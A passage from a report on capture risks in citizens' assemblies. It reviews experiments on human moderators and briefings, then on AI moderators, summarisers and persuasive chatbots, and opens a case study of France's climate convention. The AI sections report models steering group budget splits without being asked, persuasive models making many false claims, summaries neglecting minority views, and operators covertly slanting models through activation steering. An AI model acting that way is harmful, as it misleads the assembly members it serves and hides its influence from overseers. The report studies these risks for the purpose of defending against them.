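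Drop-outs can therefore undo what the quotas achieved. Suppose 10 of 40 members come from a group with a 30 per cent drop-out rate, and the other 30 have a rate of 10 per cent. On average, three people from the group and three of the others drop out, which cuts the group's share of the panel from 25 to about 21 per cent. To restore that share, half of the replacements should come from the group, although it held only a quarter of the seats.

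Organisers choose alternates to replace missing members. Some draw a complete second panel and pay everyone on it to attend the first day, which is expensive. Others add extra seats for groups that have dropped out in the past, which relies on guesswork. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out. Their algorithm then picks the alternates who should keep the panel closest to its quotas. On real data, it kept panels more representative than the usual methods did, with fewer alternates.

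The risk estimates used to choose alternates are rough. A small error in them can lead an algorithm to choose much worse alternates if it scores only whether the panel meets every quota, but only slightly worse ones if it scores how far the panel is from each quota.

The method also assumes that members drop out independently of one another. This is reasonable when they leave because of flu or childcare, but not if a faction persuades or frightens one side's members into leaving.

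Replacing members also gives the organiser a chance to influence the panel. The algorithm picks alternates by how well they fit the quotas, not by lot, and the organiser decides which of them to call up. Two alternates may match a missing member equally well on age, education and region but hold opposite views on the question. Unless a rule or a second draw settles the choice in advance, the organiser can choose between them.

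## Experiments on human moderators, expert briefings and information

Researchers measure how much moderators and briefings influence a panel's decisions by randomly assigning groups different moderators or information and comparing their conclusions. The choice of moderator mattered a great deal in experiments in São Tomé and Príncipe and at Yale University, but apparently not in Tanzania.

### How random assignment reveals a leader's influence

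In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, held a national forum on its economic priorities, including how to use oil money. Any adult could attend. People met in 148 groups at 56 sites, and the organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to the groups. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2006), Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu tested whether a group's answers depended on who led it.

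In an invented example of the test, four leaders each run ten groups, which choose whether to spend oil money on clinics or roads. Without influence from the leaders, about half the groups would choose clinics. The table shows how many groups choose clinics under three assumptions about the leaders.

| Leader | Groups led | Leaders have no influence | Leaders push in different directions | All leaders push for clinics |
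|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| Variation explained by leader | | 2% | 50% | 2% |

With random assignment, one leader's groups can differ from another's only because of luck or the leaders themselves. When leaders push in different directions, the overall result is still 20 groups out of 40, even though differences between leaders explain half of the variation in what groups chose.

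In São Tomé, the leader's identity explained more than a third of the variation in many of the outcomes. Humphreys and his co-authors use a simple model to infer leaders' power from this share. In the model, a leader who dislikes the choice a group is about to make can overturn it with probability *β*, and the share of variation explained is never larger than *β*. If the true share is one-third, leaders could therefore overturn at least a third of the choices they disliked. If leaders and groups are also both evenly split between two options, the share equals *β*², and leaders could overturn about 58 per cent of the choices they disliked.

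Luck inflates these shares when each leader runs only a few groups. With 30 to 40 leaders and 148 groups, a raw calculation would attribute roughly 20 to 27 per cent of the variation to leaders even if they had no influence. Tests that allow for luck are better evidence. After accounting for differences between sites, Humphreys and colleagues found a leader effect on nine of twelve questions, using a threshold that luck alone would pass about once in ten tests. Seven of the nine also passed a stricter threshold of one in twenty.

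The study can't show what groups would have chosen without leaders, because every group had one. In the last column of the table, all four leaders push for clinics and change the national result, but the test finds almost nothing because their groups look so alike. It would be just as hard to detect a commissioner who hired only moderators with the same bias.

The groups' answers also tended to match their leaders' own opinions. However, the researchers recorded those opinions a week after the meetings, so some leaders may have adopted their group's view. Spada and Vreeland (2013), who point this out in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, think it unlikely, because such leaders would have to be both highly influential and easily swayed.

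Leaders may have changed what groups reported more than what people believed. In private surveys before and after the forum, average opinion shifted clearly on only one question, the preferred tax rate, which fell from 16 to 11 per cent. Leaders could still have persuaded their groups in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged. But they also reported the results of the discussions they ran, so they could have changed a group's reported answer without persuading anyone.

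That risk applies to assemblies too, since their moderators also write up what members say, but the size of the effect may differ. The leaders were public officials and prominent people from civil society, and participants may have deferred to them more than panel members would to a hired moderator. The participants had also chosen to attend an open meeting.

Most assemblies are too small to use this test on their own moderators. A panel of 40 might sit at five tables with one moderator each, and organizers can't tell from a single session whether a table's results were unusual because of its moderator or its members.

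### Moderators who argue for one side

In a 2007 experiment with the 107 students in a Yale politics course, Spada and Vreeland told some moderators to take sides. The students cast binding votes on their own coursework and exams, and didn't know they were part of an experiment.

The researchers divided the students at random into 24 groups. Each group discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam. A graduate student moderated each group. Neutral moderators read a script that gave no opinion. The others read three short statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Their arguments were selective but not misleading. For example, one script included the point that three short papers require three different ideas, while a long paper can build on an earlier short one.

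The table shows support for the less popular option in each vote. These options were one short and one long paper instead of three short ones, and a single final exam on the whole course instead of a midterm and a final.

| Vote | Moderator's script | Students | Supporters before | Supporters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| Writing | For the less popular option | 32 | 4 | 12 |
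| Writing | For the more popular option | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| Exam | Neutral | 49 | 5 | 3 |
| Exam | For the less popular option | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| Exam | For the more popular option | 31 | 4 | 0 |

Moderators who argued for the long paper raised its support to 37.5 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in neutral groups. In the exam vote, moderators who argued for the single final reduced support for the more popular option from 94 to 74 per cent. Some of the students who moved away from that option said they were indifferent.

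Arguing for the more popular option seemed to have less effect, but most students already chose that option without encouragement. In neutral groups, 83 per cent chose three short papers, so a moderator could add at most 17 percentage points. In the exam vote, a moderator could add at most 6. These limits make it impossible to tell whether moderators are better at helping a minority than a majority. The 14-point gain for short papers is also doubtful, because those groups started with fewer opponents and the gain was no longer statistically clear once the researchers accounted for students' initial views.

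The 20-point effects are uncertain too. The margin of error runs from almost zero to 41 points for the writing vote, and from 4 to 36 for the exam vote. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats the students as independent, although members of a group heard the same script and influenced one another. The result is worth taking seriously mainly because it appeared in both votes.

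Some groups also had a seemingly neutral rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. This raised support for the long paper by about 17 points, whichever script the moderator read, but had no clear effect on the exam vote. A moderator who knew the quieter members' views might be able to help one side just by choosing how to share out speaking time.

A shift of 20 percentage points would change 8 votes on a panel of 40. It could raise support for a recommendation from 24 members to 32, past a 75 per cent threshold, or defeat one that would otherwise have passed. But panel members have at least four days to hear other arguments, while the students had 15 minutes. The students may also have treated a graduate student as an expert. In Park's 2012 laboratory experiment, moderators who seemed more expert had more influence.

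Other differences suggest the effect could be larger elsewhere. The students understood their coursework well, and people who know and care about a subject are usually harder to persuade. The moderators said the script left them feeling "paralyzed", but real moderators can improvise, and some have gone much further than the script. In 2009 Spada attended meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends money. Moderators there warned that people who criticised the city government would get no funding for their projects. The council doesn't choose its members by lot, but the threats show that biased moderation happens outside experiments.

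### A national sample with moderators told to stay neutral

The Tanzanian experiment came closer to a modern assembly. For *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020), Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited 401 adults from a random national sample to discuss how the country should use its newly discovered natural gas. In April 2015, 370 of them travelled to Dar es Salaam for a two-day deliberative poll. This 92 per cent acceptance rate was far above the usual rate for assemblies, so self-selection was a much smaller problem.

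Participants met in 25 groups of about 15 people and questioned panels of experts between discussions. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and reshuffled the groups halfway through. They told moderators to encourage everyone to speak and to keep their own opinions to themselves. Groups didn't have to agree on anything. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned participants to ask for their views privately.

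Participants didn't move noticeably toward their moderator's initial view. When a moderator started one point more favourable to a policy, participants ended up 0.02 points more favourable (margin of error −0.03 to 0.07). Men, richer people and educated people didn't detectably pull their groups toward their own views either, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate pull.

They also checked whether moderators' views affected reports of the discussion, using one report from the moderator and another from an independent note-taker. They write that neither report was related to the moderator's views, but their table shows a clear relationship for one of them. The more a moderator favoured a policy, the less favourable that report was, which is the opposite of what capture would produce. Some moderators may have overcorrected for their own opinions, but the text and the table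 label the reports differently, so it is unclear whether the moderator or the note-taker wrote this one. In the journal version, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022) still conclude that there is "no evidence of contamination" by moderators, which fits participants' private answers better than it fits the reports.

The result applies well to deliberative polls but less well to assemblies. The Tanzanian participants drafted nothing, so their moderators had fewer chances to steer them. James Fishkin, one of the researchers, had an interest in showing that his method works.

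### Why the results differ

| | São Tomé | Yale | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Any adult who came | Students in one course | Random national sample |
| Moderators | Officials and civil society leaders | Some read arguments for one side | Told to express no opinion |
| How researchers measured the outcome | Answers reported for each group | Secret ballot straight after discussion | Private phone interviews weeks later |
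| Effect of moderators | Over a third of the variation in many answers | Up to about 20 points | No detectable pull toward their views |

Private answers probably explain part of the difference between São Tomé and Tanzania, because a moderator can't misreport what a participant tells an interviewer. But privacy can't explain all of it, since Yale's moderators influenced secret ballots.

The moderators' instructions seem more important. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2009 study by Farrar and colleagues in which groups with active and passive moderators reached similar policy views when no moderator expressed an opinion. In a Finnish trial, opinions also shifted by similar amounts with a human moderator and on an automated platform without one. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who built the platform, report this result in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026).

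Tanzanian participants also watched a video, heard from experts and talked to two different groups over two days, so their moderator was only one of several possible influences. Any influence from a moderator may also have faded before the phone interviews. None of the three experiments varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The findings are compatible, since trained moderators who try to stay neutral can run a discussion without pulling people toward their own opinions, while those who argue for one side can move votes. None of the moderators in the Tanzanian experiment had been asked to take sides, so it offers little reassurance about what would happen if a commissioner wanted them to.

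Neutral moderators may still share a bias. Spada and Vreeland note that people in unmoderated laboratory discussions tend to drift toward extremes, while those in deliberative polls don't. They suggest that moderators trained to resolve conflict may nudge groups toward agreement without meaning to. Neither the São Tomé method nor the Tanzanian one would detect a habit that every moderator shared.

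### Separating the briefing from the discussion

The Tanzanian experiment also tested the effect of information without the event. About 300 people saw a half-hour video on the arguments for and against various gas policies but were not invited to Dar es Salaam. The table compares both this group and the people invited to the event with a control group that got neither the video nor an invitation. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average person past about 11 per cent of the population.

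| Outcome | Video only | Video and invitation to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

The video taught people something but didn't clearly change their views on any policy. Sandefur and colleagues attribute the changes after the event to deliberation itself. But the event included question-and-answer sessions with experts, which could have caused much of the change. The comparison doesn't show how much participants learned from the experts and how much they learned from one another.

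A deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, more cleanly separated the effect of the formal sessions from that of the invitation and briefing materials. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss sharing tax revenue between towns and then an airport expansion, while the other half discussed the topics in reverse order. Midway through, only the first group had discussed revenue sharing, but both had received the same invitation and materials. Any difference between the groups at that point should therefore come from the formal sessions.

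The sessions caused most of the change in attitudes to revenue sharing, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The effect on attitudes to the airport was smaller, probably because people had already heard a lot about it. Only 133 of the 1,032 people the researchers had interviewed took part, so the participants were more self-selected than those in Tanzania. Moderators and speakers would have the most influence on unfamiliar subjects if the pattern holds for assemblies.

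By contrast, Goodin and Niemeyer found in 2003 that members of a citizens' jury, a small assembly, changed their attitudes most before the formal discussion began. But their study covered a single jury without a control group, as Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues point out in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023).

Minozzi and his co-authors tested whether people could get the benefits of discussion by thinking alone. They gave 402 residents of two US states the same material on immigration reform. One group discussed it in moderated online chats, another worked through it alone with prompts to weigh the arguments, and a third could read it or skip it. Averaged over nine kinds of outcome, including satisfaction, knowledge and trust, the discussion group scored 5.8 points out of 100 higher than the third group, and the group that reflected alone scored 3.3 points higher. People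 who reflected alone gained at least as much knowledge as those who talked.

These scores measure how useful people found the exercise and what they learned, not which policies they came to support. People in the chats also had to turn up at a set time, so they may have been more committed from the start, although the researchers adjusted for measured differences. The study is a reason to take discussion seriously, but it provides little evidence about whether a faction would gain more from capturing the briefing or the moderation.

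### Slanted evidence

In Tanzania, New Haven and the immigration study, participants on the same topic were offered the same basic material, so the experiments can't show what would have happened if an organiser had left out one side's best witness, put the other side's witness last, or described a cost as a saving. In Tanzania, researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties helped prepare or approve the video's script. This was a sensible precaution, but the study had no slanted video for comparison.

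The researchers also polled 124 members of the Tanzanian elite, including government officials. The event moved ordinary participants closer to elite opinion on cash payments but further from it on exporting gas and on international oversight of the revenue. A briefing designed to serve the elite would probably not have had this mixed effect, though the one used could still have favoured economists' views.

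The Yale experiment came closest to testing slanted evidence, because its scripted moderators gave some groups accurate arguments for only one side. But those moderators also openly preferred one option, so Spada and Vreeland couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the endorsement. They listed information packs and framing among the subjects for future experiments.

Research on framing outside assemblies gives some grounds for optimism. Chong and Druckman found in 2013 that opposing frames can cancel each other out. Several laboratory studies found that framing had less effect on people who had to give reasons for their choices, as assembly members do. But in a 2006 study by Kim and colleagues, older adults were more susceptible to framing than students. None of this shows how members would respond to a slanted briefing after several days together, when some of them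 might have noticed what it left out.

Convening a second panel with a different briefing would be a weak test of whether the briefing matters. If the public is evenly split, two random panels of 40 will differ by 8 votes or more about 9 times in 100 even with identical briefings. An 8-vote gap, the size of the Yale effect, would be only modest evidence that the briefing mattered. Three panels for each briefing would detect an effect of that size about 87 per cent of the time if members decided independently. Because members of a panel influence one another, the test would need more than three panels per briefing.

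## Experiments on AI systems as moderators, summarisers and sources of information

An AI system in an assembly can moderate discussion, merge members' opinions into a group statement, and answer members' factual questions. The first two jobs open the moderation route to capture, because whoever configures the system can influence who speaks and what goes into the record. Answering factual questions opens the briefing route. One chatbot could do all three jobs, which would give its supplier access to two of the five capture routes.

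### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known experiment on merging opinions comes from the AI company Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a paper in the journal *Science*, tested a system they named the Habermas Machine. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In the experiment, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question and never spoke to one another:

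1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and kept the winner. It repeated the process to produce several statements.
5. The participants ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the top one.
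6. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the participants ranked again.

Suppose five residents discuss whether to build flats on a car park, and the second model predicts these rankings:

| Draft statement | Residents 1, 2 and 3 | Residents 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the whole car park | 1st | 3rd |
| Build on half of it | 2nd | 2nd |
| Keep the car park | 3rd | 1st |

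The Habermas Machine's counting rule picks a draft that beats every other draft head to head, so building on the whole car park wins by three votes to two. A rule that protected the least satisfied resident would pick the compromise. If the second model got one supporter's ranking backwards, keeping the car park would win. If the first model never drafted the compromise, nobody could choose it. The residents check the models' work when they rank the statements themselves, but they can only rank the statements they see.

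Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who made the system, discuss the same three weak points in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence, even if every predicted vote counted equally.

### Human mediators and a representative sample

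To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority view. The experiment is good evidence that the AI can beat amateurs at writing a statement people will endorse, but it provides little evidence about how the AI compares with professional moderators.

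Groups also moved closer together. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent, while people who only read one another's opinions didn't converge. Groups that preferred their human mediator's statement converged too, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The Sortition Foundation then recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions without hearing from experts. Views on Brexit didn't change, but opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

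Four of the five shifts were toward positions usually associated with the left, which could reflect the participants' arguments or a slant in the model. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on one side moved further toward that side, and found no clear link. But a slant that affected every group equally would produce few differences between groups, so this test could miss it. The sample also had no groups that discussed the questions without the AI.

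The results on minority views are more encouraging. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. These weights are approximate because the software that scored how far each text agreed or disagreed matched people's own ratings only moderately well. Participants' views still shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

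Critics object to making consensus the aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of goal, training data and counting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. A faction could exploit that choice even if the AI's statements were not slanted. For example, all 40 people in a discussion of AI regulation might endorse "companies should take safety seriously", which would suit a company that wanted no new obligations. Tessler and his co-authors themselves warn that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce short, bland statements.

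### AI moderators in live discussions

Moderating a live conversation also involves deciding when to speak and to whom. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city to host a sporting event. Each person had different facts, and the best city looked best only when the group pooled them. Each group had GPT-4o as a moderator, an untrained human moderator, a written reminder to share information, or no help.

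| Help | Groups in which everyone contributed a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 21% |
| Human moderator | 47% | 30% |
| AI moderator | 61% | 23% |

The AI seems to have drawn people into the discussion by addressing them individually, which it did in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human moderators. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, although GPT-4o also counted the facts. The differences in the final choice are small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that the extra facts improved decisions.

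In another experiment, AI moderators changed a decision without being asked to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide real money among charities after five-minute text chats. In the larger of two studies, each of 225 groups completed one round without a moderator, one with an AI moderator that mainly summarised, and one with an AI moderator that stepped in when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

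The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less of the budget with the summarising moderator than with none, and 5.5 points less with the other moderator. Each round split the budget among three charities, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share. The transcripts suggest that the AI repeated the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones, and that this gave those splits extra weight. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two moderators they had at least 18 chances to find a difference. Chance would rarely produce differences as clear as these two, but somebody should repeat the test.

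Participants preferred the rounds with an AI moderator, and many wrote that it made everyone feel included. But speaking turns were no more evenly shared in those rounds, and the average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 out of 5 with the AI and 4.5 without it. Participants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a moderator was neutral.

AI help doesn't always change opinions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested rewordings to one person in a heated political chat. The other person rated the conversation more highly, but neither person's policy positions changed. The user could edit or ignore each suggestion, and the assistant worked only on single messages and played no part in what the pair concluded.

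### Summaries of a thousand comments

Five people can compare a group statement with what they wrote, but hardly anyone could check a summary of 1,000 comments. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such a summary might include opinions nobody expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, merging the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then merging the clusters, so that people could inspect the result at each level. This would make checking easier, but it could also lose a view held by a few people at each table. If two people at every table want outside audits of AI companies, a view shared by 200 people could be left out of every table's statement in the first round.

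*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on comments from the American public. The researchers collected 4,500 human judgements of AI summaries. They used 3,600 of them to train a scoring model, which estimates how well a summary represents a given comment on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the other 900 to test it. For two of the questions they collected 1,000 comments each and identified minority views in two ways:

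| How the researchers defined a minority view | Gap on tariffs | Gap on how AI changes life |
|---|---|---|
| The writer thought most Americans disagreed | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software judged the content unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

For most or all of the models, the summaries represented minority comments less well than the rest. When the researchers used randomly chosen comments in place of the minority ones, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the pattern.

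The gaps are small, though, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges. Some of the self-described minority were unsure what they thought. The study shows slight but consistent neglect of minority views, although a small average gap could hide the complete loss of one rare demand. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that summaries depend on the order in which the model reads comments, but the 18-model study found no meaningful effect of order.

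Using a second AI to check the summary wouldn't help much yet. Off-the-shelf models' ratings of the summaries never correlated with human ratings above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A commissioner who wanted a particular demand left out could therefore blame the omission on ordinary compression, and an automated check might not disprove that.

### How far a conversation can move opinions

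Every member gets the same printed briefing, and critics can read it, but an AI that answers questions has a different, private conversation with each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how persuasive such conversations can be. In it, 19 models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average.

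| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Selecting a small open model's most persuasive replies | About 3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The second row matters most for capture. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. This made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a faction wouldn't need its own frontier model to do the same.

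The more persuasive models made more factual claims, and a larger share of them were wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. More than a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

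These points measure strength of agreement, not votes, so a 10-point shift doesn't mean four members of a panel of 40 would change sides. The participants also heard from one persuader with no opponent, while assembly members have days to discuss what they hear with each other. However, the newest models in the study were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are now well behind the frontier, and later work points to stronger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) states its main result in its title, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

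### Slant in a seemingly neutral assistant

A slanted assistant that appears to be answering questions is a more realistic threat to an assembly than a chatbot that openly campaigns, which the assembly would probably notice. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 points toward the model's own position on average. Voters moved over 10 points further with models the researchers had instructed to argue one side than with models given no such instruction. The instructed models account for the average effect, so the experiment is strong evidence that an operator can steer users, but only weak evidence that a model's ordinary leanings do.

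*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) reports that Fisher and colleagues found more influence from politically biased models. People who used one adopted opinions and made decisions that matched its bias.

An operator may not need a written instruction to slant a model. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a pattern of internal activity in a small Llama model that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text in about 94 per cent of pairs containing one of each. Strengthening or removing the pattern while the model wrote consistently shifted its output. Tam didn't test the effect on readers, but the method would let an operator slant a model whose published instructions looked neutral.

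Organisers can reduce the risk by limiting what the assistant does. For example, they could restrict it to documents that an independent group has approved, an option Tessler and his co-authors discuss. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI helps people think through their views before a group discussion, and tells anyone who asks for facts to look them up. The AI therefore doesn't brief participants, though a biased system could still raise some doubts and not others.

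### One moderator at every table

The case for AI moderation is still serious. Alsobay and colleagues report that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so eight of them would cost $48,000 to $96,000 for a four-day assembly. An AI would cost far less and could follow the same instructions at every table. It can also leave a complete log. If the operator kept the exact model and settings, an investigator could replay a conversation with different instructions and see what changed, which nobody can do with a human moderator.

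A consistent AI moderator gives every table the same bias. Suppose 1,000 people sit at 100 tables of ten, and each moderator's bias shifts one vote. If 100 human moderators lean in random directions, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical net effect is about 10 votes. If one AI moderates every table, the shifts all go the same way and add up to 100 votes. Adding more tables shrinks the human moderators' net effect as a share of all votes, but not the AI's.

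If the same AI moderates every table, comparing the tables won't show whether it steered the discussion. The method that revealed the influence of discussion leaders in São Tomé depends on differences between leaders, and a single AI moderator produces none. Parisi and colleagues count this uniformity as an advantage because it makes an experiment more precise. They could detect steering only because every group also had a round without AI.

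An assembly could copy these experiments by assigning human moderators to half its tables and AI moderators to the rest. The comparison would detect a 10-point shift in votes nearly nine times in ten with 1,000 members who vote independently, but only about one time in ten with a panel of 40. An ordinary assembly therefore can't rely on its own results to show that its AI moderator was fair.

A shared system also makes deliberate steering easier to hide. A commissioner who wanted 100 human moderators to favour one side would have to instruct all of them, and any could refuse or tell a journalist, whereas one employee can change an AI's instructions with a single edit. The risk would grow if AI also spoke for the members. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. If the representatives and the moderator ran on the same model, a slant in that model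 could affect them all.

### When the tool's maker is the subject

None of these experiments had a model moderate a discussion about the company that made it. An AI company that supplied the moderator for an assembly on its own conduct would have an interest in the result, control of the system and possibly access to everything members wrote. The Habermas Machine's format would add to the risk, because participants write privately and see only the group statements. If 30 of 40 members asked for outside audits and the group statement didn't mention audits, each of the 30 might assume that few others had asked for them.

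The research has a milder version of the same conflict. Everyone who wrote the Habermas Machine study worked at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if governments adopted such tools, and the paper declares no competing interests. The company published the questions and the participants' feedback, so outsiders can check part of the work. Parisi and colleagues also work there, and they reported steering that reflects badly on a Google model, so a company's interest doesn't dictate what its researchers find. It may still influence which questions they ask. The Habermas Machine study measured whether people endorsed the AI's statements, but not whether an operator could secretly slant those statements.

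The system's makers leave open who should train and run an AI mediator. Moats and Ganguly (2025) review ten public participation projects funded by OpenAI in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, and call for alternatives that might come from outside the technology industry. Using a competitor's model would help if members were considering one company's product, but much less if they were deciding how strictly to regulate AI companies in general, because the competitor would have the same stake in the answer.

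## Case studies of national assemblies in France and Ireland: agendas, experts and uptake

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met seven times between October 2019 and June 2020. It offers better evidence on capture than most assemblies because its 150 members drafted measures that were meant to become law, and about 30 researchers observed their work.

President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a planned rise in the carbon tax on fuel. He promised to pass its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The prime minister then fixed the target, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and members could decide only how to meet it "in a spirit of social justice".

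### Who ran the convention

A governance committee of 17 people set the agenda, picked most of the speakers and designed the votes. The prime minister chose its two heads, Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, who both came from think tanks. They appointed 13 others from unions, business, universities and think tanks. Two convention members, drawn by lot and replaced after each session, held the remaining seats. The committee also recruited technical experts to test the convention members' ideas and lawyers to turn them into draft legislation. Three guarantors, whom neither the government nor the committee appointed, checked that the process was impartial.

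*"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports the observers' findings and examines whether all this help took the decisions away from the members. The preprint (Giraudet, 2022) discloses that one of the 30 authors, Jean-Michel Fourniau, sat on the governance committee.

### What the agenda left out

The committee divided the members by lot into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. *Citizen's Climate Convention* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020), an account by two of the organisers, explains that these themes covered the main sources of emissions and matched everyday life, so every member had some experience to offer. But the themes concentrated on how people use energy. Giraudet and colleagues point out that the convention hardly discussed how France produces energy, including the role of nuclear power.

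*The Citizens' Convention on Climate*, published by the left-wing German political foundation Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, criticizes the proposals for other omissions, namely French banks' funding of fossil fuels abroad and the energy companies EDF and Total.

These omissions suited the banks and energy companies but may not have been deliberate. A group that starts from daily life will naturally discuss boilers and cars before bank loans.

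### How the members dropped the carbon tax

The committee did plan to have the convention discuss the carbon tax, and meant to create a separate group for it. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered the researchers' survey supported raising the tax. Then, during a debate with economists in the second session, a few members interrupted angrily and said they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. One cited a question in the researchers' own survey as proof of a hidden agenda. (The researchers later agreed that a few questions could look biased, and reworded them.)

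The members never reopened the debate. In the last session, 57 per cent of the 105 people who voted backed a five-year pause before any discussion of an increase.

Most of the experts favoured the tax, and some people suspected that Macron had convened the assembly to revive it. Its rejection is therefore good evidence that neither the experts nor the president could dictate the result. It is weaker evidence that the members decided freely. About half of those surveyed had supported an increase, but the members dropped the subject without a vote after an outburst by a few people. Some supporters may have changed their minds, and others may have kept quiet. A faction with a few forceful members on a panel could get a subject dropped in the same way.

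### Experts who overstepped

Nearly 130 outside speakers addressed the assembly's members. Giraudet and colleagues found that the committee often gave no criteria for choosing them, and that several of the members' requests for speakers went unmet. They saw experts push some measures and discourage others, while facilitators only sometimes defended the members' view. One of the committee's heads spoke as an expert, and other committee members and a guarantor gave assembly members their opinions on particular measures.

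Pech and Pisani-Ferry describe a stricter separation, in which the committee only opened and closed the sessions, except when Tubiana gave a talk on the Paris climate agreement. The observers' account is more convincing here, because Pech was defending a committee he had led. The organisers also point to 23 hearings that presented contrasting views, and to volunteer academics who checked facts on request. But according to the observers, speakers usually took turns and couldn't challenge one another's evidence. Members sent the fact-checkers only about 30 requests in the early sessions.

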